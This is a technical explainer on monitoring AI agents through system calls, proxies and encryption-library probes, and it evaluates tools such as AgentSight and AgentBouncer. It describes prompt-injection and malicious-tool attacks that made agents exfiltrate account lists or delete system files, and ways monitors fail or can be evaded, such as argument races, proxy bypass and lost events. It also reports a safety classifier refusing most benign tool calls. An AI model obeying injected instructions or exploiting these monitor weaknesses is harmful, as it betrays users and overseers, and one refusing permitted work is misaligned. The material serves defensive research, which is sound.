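# Monitoring AI agents' HTTPS traffic: system-call interception, configured proxies and transparent proxies with local TLS termination

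## What an agent sends and where it can be observed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or fetching a web page, and ordinary code carries them out. The model usually runs in a provider's data centre while the agent program runs on a developer's laptop or a company server, so the two communicate over the internet using HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's request protocol. The agent program and the commands it runs also send HTTPS requests to code hosts, package registries and other services the task requires. People who run agents have good reason to monitor this traffic, since an agent may leak a password or follow instructions that a stranger planted in a document. However, HTTPS encryption is designed to keep third parties from reading it.

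A monitor on an agent's machine can observe the agent's activity at several points. It can record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel to do things such as open a file or a network connection. It can read text inside the encryption library before the library encrypts it. It can also use a proxy, an intermediary that receives the agent's connections and forwards its requests. The agent's own settings direct connections to a configured proxy, while the operating system redirects them to a transparent proxy without needing the agent's cooperation. Either kind of proxy can read the content only if it ends the encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the server, an arrangement called local TLS termination (TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic).

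### The agent loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a monitoring tool for Linux, describes the architecture that popular agents share: a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes text between them. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its messages one by one.

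Codex first combines its instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request into a single JSON document. It makes a model call by sending this document to the provider in an HTTP POST request. The reply arrives as a stream of small events, sometimes with only a few characters of text each, so an observer must reassemble it to read it. If the reply ends with a request for a tool call, such as printing a file, the agent program runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and makes another model call. This loop stops when the model replies with a message to the user instead. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

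Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and either the customer's code or the provider's servers then perform the operation. A monitor on the customer's machine is well placed to observe operations performed by the customer's code, but badly placed to observe those performed on the provider's servers.

Codex resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the total volume grows with the square of the number of calls. If each round adds 2 KiB, a hundred calls send about 10 MiB to convey 200 KiB of distinct text. This repetition takes up storage, but it also means that a monitor able to read one late call can recover the earlier commands and their results. The model's full reasoning is sent in a field that only the provider can decrypt, alongside a readable summary. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter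 list of items, one of which is also readable only by the provider. A monitor that starts reading after this replacement cannot recover the missing text from later calls.

### A bug fix in five actions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program parses dates. While working on it, the agent does five things.

- (A) It makes a model call with a body of 40 KiB, containing its instructions, the bug report and the source files it has read so far.
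- (B) It installs a package from the shell.
- (C) It uploads a file to a host that the company's rules permit.
- (D) It calls a local tool server over standard input and output, and the tool server deletes a file.
- (E) It asks for a web search, which runs on the provider's servers.

The model call is the simplest case because the agent program itself opens a connection to the provider and sends the request. In the package installation, the agent starts a shell, which starts a package manager, which opens its own connections to a registry. The package manager may use a different encryption library and different proxy settings from the agent's. The upload may come from the agent program or from a command that the agent starts.

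The file deletion takes a different route. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between agents and tool servers. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* specification (2026), the agent launches the tool server as a subprocess, writes one JSON message per line to its standard input and reads the answers from its standard output, without a network connection. The protocol also has an HTTP transport, and according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), messages have the same meaning on both. The same request to delete a file can therefore stay on the machine or cross the network, depending on the tool server's configuration. Restricting the shell does not necessarily prevent the deletion either. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

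The web search crosses the network only as part of a model call. Anthropic runs such searches in a loop inside its own infrastructure, and a single request can trigger several before a reply comes back. The customer's machine never connects to the sites that the search reads. The reply lists which server-side tools ran and what they returned, so a monitor that can read it has only the provider's account of the search.

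### Opening the connection

Before the agent can send the 40 KiB model call (A), it needs an encrypted connection to the provider. It usually looks up the IP address for the provider's domain name, then makes a system call to have the kernel open a connection to that address, normally on port 443. The TLS handshake then begins. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, sets out the sequence.

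The client opens with a ClientHello message, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers it accepts and includes its half of a key exchange. The message normally also names the server the client is trying to reach, in the SNI (server name indication) field, because one address may host many sites. The server answers with a ServerHello that contains its half of the exchange, and both sides compute the same secret keys from the two halves. Everything after the ServerHello is encrypted, including the server's certificate, which an observer could read under the older TLS 1.2.

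A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. The client should accept it only if the signature leads back to a certificate authority (CA) that the client trusts. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, also requires the client to compare the identity in the certificate with the one it meant to reach. The server signs a record of the handshake with the certificate's matching private key, so an impostor cannot pose as the server with only a copy of its certificate. If the client does not recognise the CA, it closes the connection, usually after sending an "unknown_ca" alert.

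A decrypting proxy does not have the provider's private key, so to pass these checks it must present its own certificate, issued for the provider's name and signed by a CA that someone has added to the client's list of trusted authorities. If the CA is not on that list, the agent fails to connect.

With some older forms of TLS, a monitor could record the ciphertext and decrypt it later with the server's private key. In TLS 1.3, every public-key exchange uses temporary values, and once both sides have erased them, the long-term key cannot decrypt the recording. A monitor therefore has to obtain the plaintext or the session keys at one end of the connection, or act as one of the ends itself.

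### Following the request

Inside the agent program, the request's path, headers (including the credential that identifies the customer) and 40 KiB body are all plaintext. The program passes this text to its TLS library. In OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, SSL_write accepts outgoing text and SSL_read returns replies. Zheng and colleagues attach their probes to these functions because they handle requests before encryption and replies after decryption.

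The library cuts the text into records of at most 16,384 (2^14) bytes and encrypts each one. The body alone is 40,960 bytes, so the request needs at least three records. Every record has an unencrypted five-byte header with a type, a version and a length, but the type field has the same value on every encrypted record, so an observer can't use it to tell what is inside. With the common AES-GCM ciphers, a record is 22 bytes longer than the text in it, so someone who holds only the ciphertext can estimate the length of the request to within a small margin. The standard lets clients pad their records to make this estimate less accurate.

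The records then go to the kernel through further system calls. A monitor at this point can read the destination address and port, the number of bytes, the time and which process made the call, but the content is normally already encrypted. The ClientHello passed the same way earlier, so a monitor that captures and parses it can also read the server name.

Packets on the network don't identify the process that sent them. An observer there can still see the addresses and ports, the sizes and timing of the packets, and the server name in the ClientHello. The server name is useful but weak evidence, because the client can write any name there and a passive observer can't check it against the certificate, which is encrypted.

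The server name may also be encrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, defines an extension with which the client encrypts its real ClientHello under a public key that the hosting provider has published, then wraps the result in an outer ClientHello with innocuous values. An observer can then tell which hosting provider the client is contacting but not which of that provider's sites. An unencrypted name lookup or the IP address may still reveal the site, though lookups can be encrypted too and many sites share addresses. Clients without a suitable key may send a dummy version of the extension, so its presence does not prove that a client is hiding a name. A defender who depends on server names has to decide beforehand whether to block connections that lack a usable one.

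A proxy on the same machine receives the request after the client's library has encrypted it. A proxy that only forwards the bytes can read roughly what a network observer can, but one that terminates TLS can read the full text, as the provider's server can.

### Coverage, content and attribution

The TLS library and the terminating proxy expose the most text, but a monitor needs more than readable text, so ranking these observation points by that alone would be a mistake. Three questions apply to each layer.

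A layer's coverage is the share of the agent's activity that passes through it. A monitor that could read every byte on the network would still not observe the deletion of the file (D). It would find only the model's request for the deletion in one reply and the tool server's report of the outcome in the next model call. If the tool server deleted a different file, or several, the network traffic might not reveal it, but file-related system calls would.

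The monitor needs to read the content to judge whether the upload (C) is acceptable. The company permits the host, so the address and server name look normal whether the file is a test log or a list of passwords. The byte count might raise a suspicion, but it could hardly confirm or rule it out.

Attribution is the monitor's ability to tie activity to its cause and its effect. In the messages that Bolin reproduces, a tool request and its result have the same call identifier, so a monitor with the plaintext can pair them reliably. The kernel's records don't include that identifier; they identify activity by process number, which the JSON doesn't include. To connect the model's request for a package (B) with the dozen processes that the package manager then starts, a monitor has to infer the link from timing, from which process started which, or from matching text. Zheng and colleagues call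 the distance between an agent's intent and its system actions the semantic gap.

### Honest programs and hostile code

Whether a layer is good enough also depends on what the defender assumes about the monitored side.

One assumption is that the agent program is trustworthy but may receive hostile input. Zheng and colleagues staged such a case by telling a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, treating this as a build step. Because nobody had tampered with the agent program, it still used its usual encryption library and would presumably have obeyed its usual proxy settings, so a monitor that relied on either could have kept working during the attack.

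The other assumption is that the code itself is hostile, written by someone who expects a monitor and wants to avoid it. A configured proxy records only the traffic of programs that follow the proxy setting. Hostile code has no reason to follow it, so the proxy's log may look complete while connections go elsewhere. A rule outside the program's control can prevent this by blocking every connection that doesn't go through the proxy.

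Zheng and colleagues describe their approach as observing an agent at tamper-proof boundaries instead of trusting it to cooperate. That description fits the kernel better than the encryption library, because a program ordinarily needs the kernel to reach the network but doesn't have to encrypt its text with the library being monitored.

Both assumptions can apply within a single run. The agent program that makes the model call (A) may be trustworthy, while the package it installs (B) may contain an installation script by an unknown author that runs on the same machine with the same user's permissions. An honest agent that has read a hostile instruction can also download and start a hostile program. A defender therefore has to decide which assumption applies to each process, and a layer that is adequate for the agent's model calls may be inadequate for the commands those calls lead to.

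## System-call monitoring: what the kernel sees of an encrypted request

The agent program, the package manager and the tool server in the bug-fix example may use different encryption libraries and proxy settings, but they all rely on the kernel to open files and connections. A monitor that records system calls can therefore cover all three. It can log the full path of a deleted file, but for a model call it records little more than an address and byte counts.

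### The log of a model call

To make the model call (A), the agent program first calls socket, which creates an endpoint for network traffic and returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the endpoint. It then calls connect with the descriptor, the provider's IP address and the port. Finally, it calls write to send bytes and read to receive them, though some programs use equivalents such as send and recv. In the log below, the address, the process number and the sizes of the handshake and reply are invented, and the end of the handshake and the HTTP headers are omitted.

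| Process | Call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4210 (agent) | socket | IPv4, TCP | descriptor 7 |
| 4210 (agent) | connect | descriptor 7, 203.0.113.10, port 443 | success |
| 4210 (agent) | write | descriptor 7, 517 bytes | 517 bytes sent |
| 4210 (agent) | read | descriptor 7 | 3,900 bytes received |
| 4210 (agent) | write | descriptor 7, 16,406 bytes | 16,406 bytes sent |
| 4210 (agent) | write | descriptor 7, 16,406 bytes | 16,406 bytes sent |
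| 4210 (agent) | write | descriptor 7, 8,214 bytes | 8,214 bytes sent |
| 4210 (agent) | read | descriptor 7 | 1,380 bytes received |

The three large writes carry the 40,960-byte request body as two full TLS records of 16,384 bytes and one of 8,192. TLS adds 22 bytes to each record (a five-byte header, one byte for the content type and a 16-byte authentication tag), so the kernel receives 40,960 + 3 × 22 = 41,026 bytes. A library may pass several records in one call, which changes the number of log entries but not the total number of bytes.

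A defender can work out from this log that process 4210 sent about 40 KiB to port 443 at a certain address, but not whether the data contained a bug report or a customer database. Copying the buffer that the program passes to `write` would yield only ciphertext.

The log is better for identifying who made the request, because the kernel also records which process started which. Zheng and colleagues use those records to build a tree of the agent and all its descendant processes, so they can trace a package manager's connection back to the agent that started it.

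### The install, the upload and the deletion

The package installation (B) and the upload (C) both appear as a connection to an IP address on port 443, followed by unreadable bytes. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), which describes a system that checks coding agents' system calls, gives almost the same pair as an example: installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker's server. An installation mostly receives data and an upload mostly sends it, so the number of bytes sent and received can help distinguish them, but a very short upload would be hard to notice.

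A defender can learn more from the file activity around the connection. A process usually has to open a file before uploading it, and the open call contains the path. If a process opens a credentials file and then writes a similar number of bytes to a socket, the defender has good reason to investigate. This is not proof, because the process may have opened the file for another purpose and sent something else.

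The local tool server's deletion of a file (D) is the easiest of the five actions to observe. The server makes a call such as unlink, with the file's path as its argument, and the log records the process, the path and the result. If the server deleted three files when the model had asked for one, the log would normally contain three entries. The deletion request also passes through the kernel as plaintext, because the agent writes its JSON message to the tool server without encrypting it. A monitor could copy that message and compare it with what the server did, but security tools rarely capture the contents of buffers, according to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026).

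The web search on the provider's servers (E) adds bytes to the model call's reads and writes but no separate system calls.

### Recording a call and holding a call

Some monitors only observe system calls, while others mediate them, which means that the call waits until the monitor has allowed or denied it.

Monitoring tools on Linux mostly use tracepoints and kernel probes. A tracepoint is a fixed place in the kernel's code, such as the entry to a system call, that developers have provided for monitoring. A kernel probe can be attached to almost any kernel function, but that function may change in the next kernel version. Either can run a small eBPF program that records the event. The kernel loads this program only if it can verify that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. These checks limit the damage a faulty monitor can do, but they don't protect the monitor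 from an attacker who already controls the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing which agent process touched which file, states that it assumes a trustworthy kernel, eBPF runtime and loader.

Observing system calls takes fairly little processor time. Houssel and colleagues measured the extra processor time on a 24-core machine while it handled 50,000 HTTP connections, wrote 50,000 files and started 50,000 processes. Tracepoints on the entry to the relevant calls added 1.43%, 8.63% and 1.22% respectively, and kernel probes added slightly more. A record made at entry shows only that the program attempted an operation. To find out whether the kernel allowed it, these monitors need a second attachment at the exit, which adds more overhead.

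Mediation needs a different mechanism, such as seccomp, a Linux facility that filters the system calls of a process and its children. The filter receives the call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow pointers into the program's memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. File paths and network addresses are behind such pointers, so a filter can forbid connect altogether but can't permit one address and forbid another. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes the same problem for files, where a harmless and a harmful use of one call may differ only in the path.

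Seccomp's user notification feature avoids this limit by leaving the decision to another process, the supervisor. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the sequence:

1. The program makes a system call, and the filter returns a value that asks for a notification.
2. The kernel suspends the calling thread without executing the call.
3. The supervisor receives the call's number, its arguments and the identity of the thread. It can then read the program's memory to find the path or address.
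4. The supervisor answers with an error, with a result of its own, or with an instruction to execute the call after all.

Because the supervisor is an ordinary program, it can take its time and even consult a language model.

Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, the other common option, are checkpoints deeper in the kernel, placed just before sensitive operations such as creating a file. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that an eBPF program attached to one of these hooks can enforce a policy as well as record events. The program has to decide inside the kernel in a limited number of steps, so these hooks suit fixed rules much better than questions that take a language model several seconds to answer.

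### Reacting after the event

A monitor that only observes can still intervene by stopping the process. AgentSentinel (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), built for agents that operate a whole computer, works roughly this way. It traces processes, files and network access, and suspends a process when it detects a sensitive operation. Fixed rules and a language model then examine the operation together with the agent's task, and AgentSentinel either resumes the process or terminates it. Hu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 79.6% on their own set of 60 attack scenarios, whereas 87% of the attacks succeeded against unprotected agents.

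Hu and colleagues say that this design intervenes before a sensitive operation executes. Joos and Pradel, who ran AgentSentinel as a baseline, found that it often acted too late. In one test, an attacker gave the agent a tool called validate_patch, which checked a patch but also deleted a system file containing the password hashes of user groups. AgentSentinel correctly judged the deletion malicious and killed the process, but the file was already gone. The two accounts may be compatible, because suspending a process prevents any later operations even if the call that raised the alarm has finished.

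For many kinds of harm, that one call is enough. Deleting a file takes one system call, and a short secret fits into a single write. Joos and Pradel counted 24 attacks that took full effect even though AgentSentinel terminated the process, and another 37 that had a partial effect before it stopped them, such as a truncated upload that still reached the attacker's server. A defender who relies on this kind of monitor should keep backups and be ready to replace credentials. The monitor can prevent the first harmful call only if it holds the call before it executes.

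### Arguments that change between check and use

Even if the monitor holds a system call while checking it, a time-of-check to time-of-use race can make the kernel act on something the monitor didn't approve. Simple numbers travel in processor registers, and the kernel copies them immediately. A path or network address stays in the program's own memory, and the call contains only a pointer to it. The monitor follows the pointer to read the path, and the kernel follows it again a little later. If another thread changes the path between the two reads, the monitor approves one file and the kernel opens a different one.

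*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) described several versions of this problem from experience with Janus, a tool that confined programs by screening their system calls. Some didn't involve the program's memory. For example, a path can refer to a different file after another process replaces a link or moves a directory. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson (2007) tested three monitoring systems and exploited such races in all of them. In one toolkit, 16 of the 23 monitoring modules for Unix had at least one flaw of this kind.

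Watson also showed that the race affects monitors that never block anything. If the monitor and the kernel copy an argument at different moments, the log can record a harmless command when a harmful one ran. This false entry may be worse for an investigator than a missing one, because the log still looks complete.

The Linux man-pages strongly warn developers not to use seccomp's user notification to implement a security policy. While a call waits for the supervisor's decision, another thread can change its arguments. If the supervisor then lets the call continue, the kernel reads the changed arguments. The supervisor should therefore let a call continue only if some other mechanism would stop an unsafe version of it. The Linux kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy all arguments into their own memory before deciding. The supervisor then bases its decision on a single version, but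 the kernel may still use a different one if the original call continues.

A slow decision makes this worse. In a system that passed decisions to a separate process, Watson measured windows of more than 100,000 processor cycles, or about 30 microseconds on the test machine. A language model that takes three seconds to answer leaves a window about 100,000 times as long.

To prevent a program from changing a system call's arguments after they are checked, the supervisor can perform the operation itself, using its own copy of the arguments, and give the program the result. For an open call, it opens the file and places the descriptor in the program, which Linux has supported since version 5.9. Garfinkel had Janus copy the arguments into kernel memory, where the program could not alter them, and made the kernel use that copy. Watson argued that the lasting solution was to put the checks inside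 the kernel, next to the operations they control. LSM hooks follow this approach. They run after the kernel has copied the arguments, so they are much less vulnerable to such changes.

Many current tools have not adopted these remedies. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one vulnerable pointer, including 96 that take a pointer to a file name or file handle and eight that take a pointer to a network address. Tools that attach tracepoints or kernel probes to these calls remain exposed. Zheng and colleagues use kernel probes to monitor openat2, connect and execve, which all take such pointers, so describing the kernel as a tamper-proof boundary, as they do, overstates its security. The description is accurate enough for an honest agent that has read a hostile instruction, but less accurate for hostile code that runs several threads.

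### Missing context and missing events

The meaning of a system call often depends on earlier calls. To interpret "write to descriptor 7", a monitor has to know which connection or file descriptor 7 currently refers to. Janus kept its own record of each network socket's protocol, but its programmers had overlooked a call that makes an existing descriptor refer to a different socket, so Janus could apply the wrong rule. The mistake survived for several years, although a number of people had read the code. Garfinkel's remedy was to ask the kernel for the current state at the time of each decision. The kernel should also resolve file paths, in the context of the monitored process, because two processes can have different working directories and even different root directories.

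The defender also has to choose which processes to monitor. A program can access a file indirectly, through a helper process that is already running or through an open descriptor received from another process. Zheng and colleagues monitor the agent and its descendants, including a tool server that the agent launches. A tool server that was already running when the agent started would not be a descendant, so a defender would have to add it to the monitored set.

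The volume of events is another difficulty. In Joos and Pradel's tests, an average bug-fixing task produced about 28,000 file, network and process requests that needed a decision. An observing monitor typically writes its records to a fixed-size buffer, from which a separate program collects them. If records arrive faster than this program can process them, some are lost. Zheng and colleagues reduce the risk by filtering inside the kernel to discard events from unrelated processes. Overload is less of a problem for a mediating monitor, because the calls wait and the monitored program only slows down.

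Little is known about how often existing tools lose events. Houssel and colleagues examined 13 tools and concluded that most could not guarantee the integrity and availability of the events they captured. They found only one earlier provenance system whose developers had evaluated availability. A defender should at least count lost records and treat any loss as an alert, because the log looks the same whether the record of a deletion was lost or the deletion never happened.

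Some kernel interfaces let programs request operations without making a separate system call for each one, so a defender should disable any such interfaces the agent doesn't need and check the operations themselves.

### AgentBouncer: a language model that rules on system calls

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, combines seccomp's user notification with a language model as an arbiter. It intercepts the file, network and process calls that an agent's tools make. It treats the agent program and the model provider as trusted, so it doesn't vet the agent's calls to the model (A).

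For each request, AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run. It then consults a fixed list of 60 rules that allow common operations, such as running standard system programs. Next it checks whether the arbiter has already approved a wider area, such as a temporary folder that a test is filling with files. If none of these applies, it sends the request to the arbiter, together with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making that call.

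The arbiter judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It denies unsafe requests, however necessary they appear, and allows safe requests that the task clearly needs. The less obvious the need, the more certain the arbiter must be that the request is safe. For example, the agent may add a line to the user's shell start-up file if its task is to change the search path for programs, but not if its task is to update a README. A denied call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the agent receives a short explanation along with the tool's output.

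To test this, Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with real bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal in four ways, which makes 340 attacks:

- Prompt injection: text in the task description tells the agent to run a harmful command.
- Malicious tool: a tool does what it advertises and secretly does harm as well.
- Poisoned environment: a harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description presents it as a compulsory check.
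- Poisoned repository: harmful code runs when the agent runs the project's tests or imports it.

They compared AgentBouncer with six baselines. One was the agent without supervision, and another was AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules to tool calls. Two used Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, one to screen the initial prompt and the other to screen every tool call. The last two were Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan, and AgentSentinel, which reacts to system events. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 85 for each delivery method, then the results of runs without any attack.

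| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository | Tasks solved, no attack | Benign tool calls failed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 5 | 76 | 0 | 17 | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on prompt | 43 | 85 | 74 | 84 | 75.29% | – |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 0 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 1.18% | 71.57% |
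| Drift | 29 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 14 | 43 | 22 | 36 | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 11 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer reduced the overall success rate of the attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did without supervision. Drift and the prompt classifier stopped none of the malicious tools, because neither the prompt nor the tool call contained anything suspicious and the harm was visible only in the system calls. Llama Guard on tool calls looks nearly as effective as AgentBouncer at stopping attacks, but it refused so many harmless actions that the agent could hardly work. AgentSpec stopped the poisoned scripts by forbidding the agent to run Python, which also prevented it from testing its own code.

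AgentBouncer denied at least one system call in 3.42% of the benign tool calls, but only 0.25% of them failed. In the attack runs, most of the mistaken denials concerned the system's list of user accounts, which commands such as ls read to display names. Without it, they display numbers instead. But Garfinkel found several programs that ignored a failed attempt to give up their own privileges and kept running with full privileges. Garfinkel recommended either allowing such calls or stopping the program entirely.

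AgentBouncer's supervision added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task to a running time of about a minute. The delay would irritate someone waiting at a terminal but matters less for an agent that works unattended. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost because it consulted a language model about 64 times per task, compared with about eight for AgentBouncer.

Without the fixed rules and stored decisions, AgentBouncer would have needed the arbiter for nearly all of the 28,000 requests, which would have taken about $13 and 25.5 hours per task. When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and denied everything that the fixed rules didn't allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks because it could no longer write to the repository. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and arbiter, 7.65% of the attacks succeeded and the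 agent solved 87.06% of its tasks, so the approach does not depend on one model.

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that were not clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing further with it. Others exploited a limitation unrelated to encryption: the arbiter sees that a program is trying to write to the shell start-up file, but not the content to be written. Five of the 20 attacks of this type succeeded. Stored decisions caused two more failures. In one, the arbiter had approved reading a harmless file and extended the approval to a large system directory that also contained the attacker's target.

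The arbiter can also be misled. It never receives tool output, but it reads the task description, and the two delivery methods that tamper with this description succeeded twice as often as the other two (14.12% against 7.06%). An action that causes harm later, such as planting code for another system to run the next day, may also appear safe when the arbiter examines it.

Joos and Pradel tested a single agent program and claim no formal guarantees. They don't list the argument race among AgentBouncer's limitations, even though it uses the mechanism that the Linux man-pages warn about and its arbiter takes 3.3 seconds per decision. AgentBouncer may perform some operations on the program's behalf, which would prevent the race for those operations, but they don't say that it does. The attacks in the test aimed to harm the machine, its data or third parties, not to defeat the monitor. The results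 are therefore strong evidence about manipulated agents and ordinary malicious scripts, but weaker evidence about code written to evade AgentBouncer.

### What a connect call leaves out

Even if a monitor pauses every system call, a `connect` call gives it only an IP address and a port. The call lacks the domain name, HTTP method, URL and body, which an arbiter needs to tell a package download from data theft. Joos and Pradel therefore added a proxy that decrypts the traffic of the agent's tools.

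AgentBouncer allows connect calls to the proxy and to the machine itself, and denies all others. A tool that ignores its proxy settings therefore cannot reach the network. The proxy sends the arbiter the method, URL and body of each HTTP request, and forwards the request only if the arbiter allows it. For connections that use neither HTTP nor HTTPS, the arbiter still receives only the destination host and port.

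In 100 attacks that used the network, AgentSentinel's auditor, which had no access to URLs or bodies, classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times. AgentBouncer made that mistake twice. The two systems differ in other respects, and Joos and Pradel did not test AgentBouncer without its proxy, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from decryption. One of their attacks illustrates how decryption helps. A script tried to read a security configuration file and send the contents to an outside server. With three of the four delivery methods, AgentBouncer's arbiter allowed the read, which was harmless in itself. It denied the upload every time because the proxy had given it the destination and the text of the file.

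## Reading the text inside the agent's own encryption library

AgentBouncer needed a decrypting proxy because the system calls it checks carry only ciphertext. A library probe gets the text another way, by attaching a small eBPF program to the encryption library's functions that receive or return plaintext and copying the text there. The agent still connects directly to the provider and checks the provider's real certificate, so the defender doesn't have to install a proxy or a new CA. Mainstream tools now use this method. For example, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, offers an eBPF tool that extracts the content of calls to OpenAI and Anthropic.

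### From a function call to a readable message

To attach a probe, the monitor first has to find the function. Most libraries include a symbol table, which lists the names of functions and their positions in the file. The monitor looks up SSL_write in this table and has the kernel set a breakpoint at the listed position. Each time a thread reaches the breakpoint, the kernel runs the eBPF program and then lets the thread continue. If several programs load the same OpenSSL file, one breakpoint covers them all.

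SSL_write takes a handle for the TLS connection, a pointer to the plaintext and the plaintext's length. When the agent sends the model call (A), the probe follows the pointer and copies the request before OpenSSL encrypts it. Capturing a reply requires two probes, because the buffer the agent passes to SSL_read doesn't yet contain the reply when the function starts. The first saves the buffer's address, and the second copies the decrypted text when the function returns.

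A probe can copy only a limited amount of text. An eBPF program has a 512-byte stack and can't freely allocate memory while it runs, so it copies text through a fixed-size buffer. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) captures up to 16 KiB of each write, which would be less than half of the 40 KiB request if the agent passed it to the library in one piece. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at about 128 KiB. AgentSight's limit is 512 KB, which may still truncate large requests, according to *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (eunomia, February 2026), an account by the tool's developers.

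Long sessions can reach these limits. If each call adds 2 KiB, the 40 KiB request grows to 128 KiB after 44 more calls. Agents such as Codex append new messages to the end of the conversation, so truncation is likely to remove the output of the latest command and keep text the monitor already has. Bao and colleagues flag truncated records and lost bytes, so an investigator at least knows when a record is incomplete.

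The copied pieces go to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which assembles them into messages. Streamed replies need the most work. In one capture of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eunomia recorded 3,043 reads and 45 writes. The program may also have to decompress a reply to tell whether it contains a tool call.

The probe runs on the thread that called the library, so the kernel can supply the process ID with each copy of the text. Matching the text to a connection is harder when a process has several open. OpenSSL usually makes its write system call on the same thread right after encrypting the text, so the monitor can take the file descriptor from that call. Gopalakrishna traces the library's handle to a socket and port. In a test with two interleaved connections in one process, this method matched a malicious upload to the correct connection.

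Attaching the probes requires root privileges, and the captured text includes the header with the customer's credential. In AgentSight's documentation, Zheng and colleagues advise users to treat the logs as sensitive. A defender should also remove credentials before storing the text.

### Linking a reply to what the machine did

With both the text and the kernel's events, a monitor can compare what the model asked for with what happened, such as which files the tool server deleted (D). But it first has to work out which events belong to which reply. AgentSight uses three signals:

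- Process ancestry: the event comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
- Time: the event follows a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments: a file name, URL or command from the reply reappears in the arguments of a system call.

When the model requests the package installation (B), all three signals should agree. The reply contains the command, the agent starts a shell almost immediately, and the shell's arguments contain the same command. Only ancestry links the package manager's later connections to the agent, because the time window has closed by then and the reply may not have contained the registry's address.

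Together, the signals are closer to circumstantial evidence, although Zheng and colleagues write that they definitively establish causation. For example, a test runner that the agent started ten minutes earlier may open a file half a second after an unrelated reply that mentions the same file.

AgentSight then gives the linked events to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns an explanation with a confidence score. This analysis runs while the agent continues, so it can raise an alarm but doesn't pause the agent's actions.

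Zheng and colleagues tried the tool on three cases. In the attack with the hidden instruction on a web page, AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In another case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository. The trace still contained 3,153 events after merging, and it showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

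Reducing 521 events to 37 makes a trace short enough for a person to read, but it doesn't show that the links are correct. Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm or missed-attack rates, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often.

They also ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. The tool made the agent 3.4% slower at understanding a repository, 4.9% slower at writing code and 0.4% slower at compiling. The advertised overhead of less than 3% is the average of these figures (2.9%).

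### Actions that outlast the agent

Process ancestry and timing can't link an action to the agent if an unrelated process carries it out later. Bao and colleagues give the example of a compromised agent that writes a script and schedules it with cron, the system's job scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. The agent may have exited by then, and cron was never its descendant, so AgentSight doesn't collect these events.

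*Agent-Warden* describes one remedy, in which the agent's processes start with a mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark, and so does any process that later reads the file. In tests, this slowed the machine's workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Agent-Warden doesn't read the model's traffic, though, so a mark links an action to the agent but not to the model call behind it.

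AgentLoupe adds that information by labelling each prompt. Its library probe recognises a new prompt from keywords near the start of the message, and the kernel program gives the prompt a number as its label. The thread that sent the prompt carries the label, and its child processes inherit it. A labelled process passes the label to the files it writes, and any process that opens or executes one of those files receives it. Labels can also pass between processes through sockets. In the cron attack, the script got the label when the agent wrote it, so the process that runs the script receives the label too.

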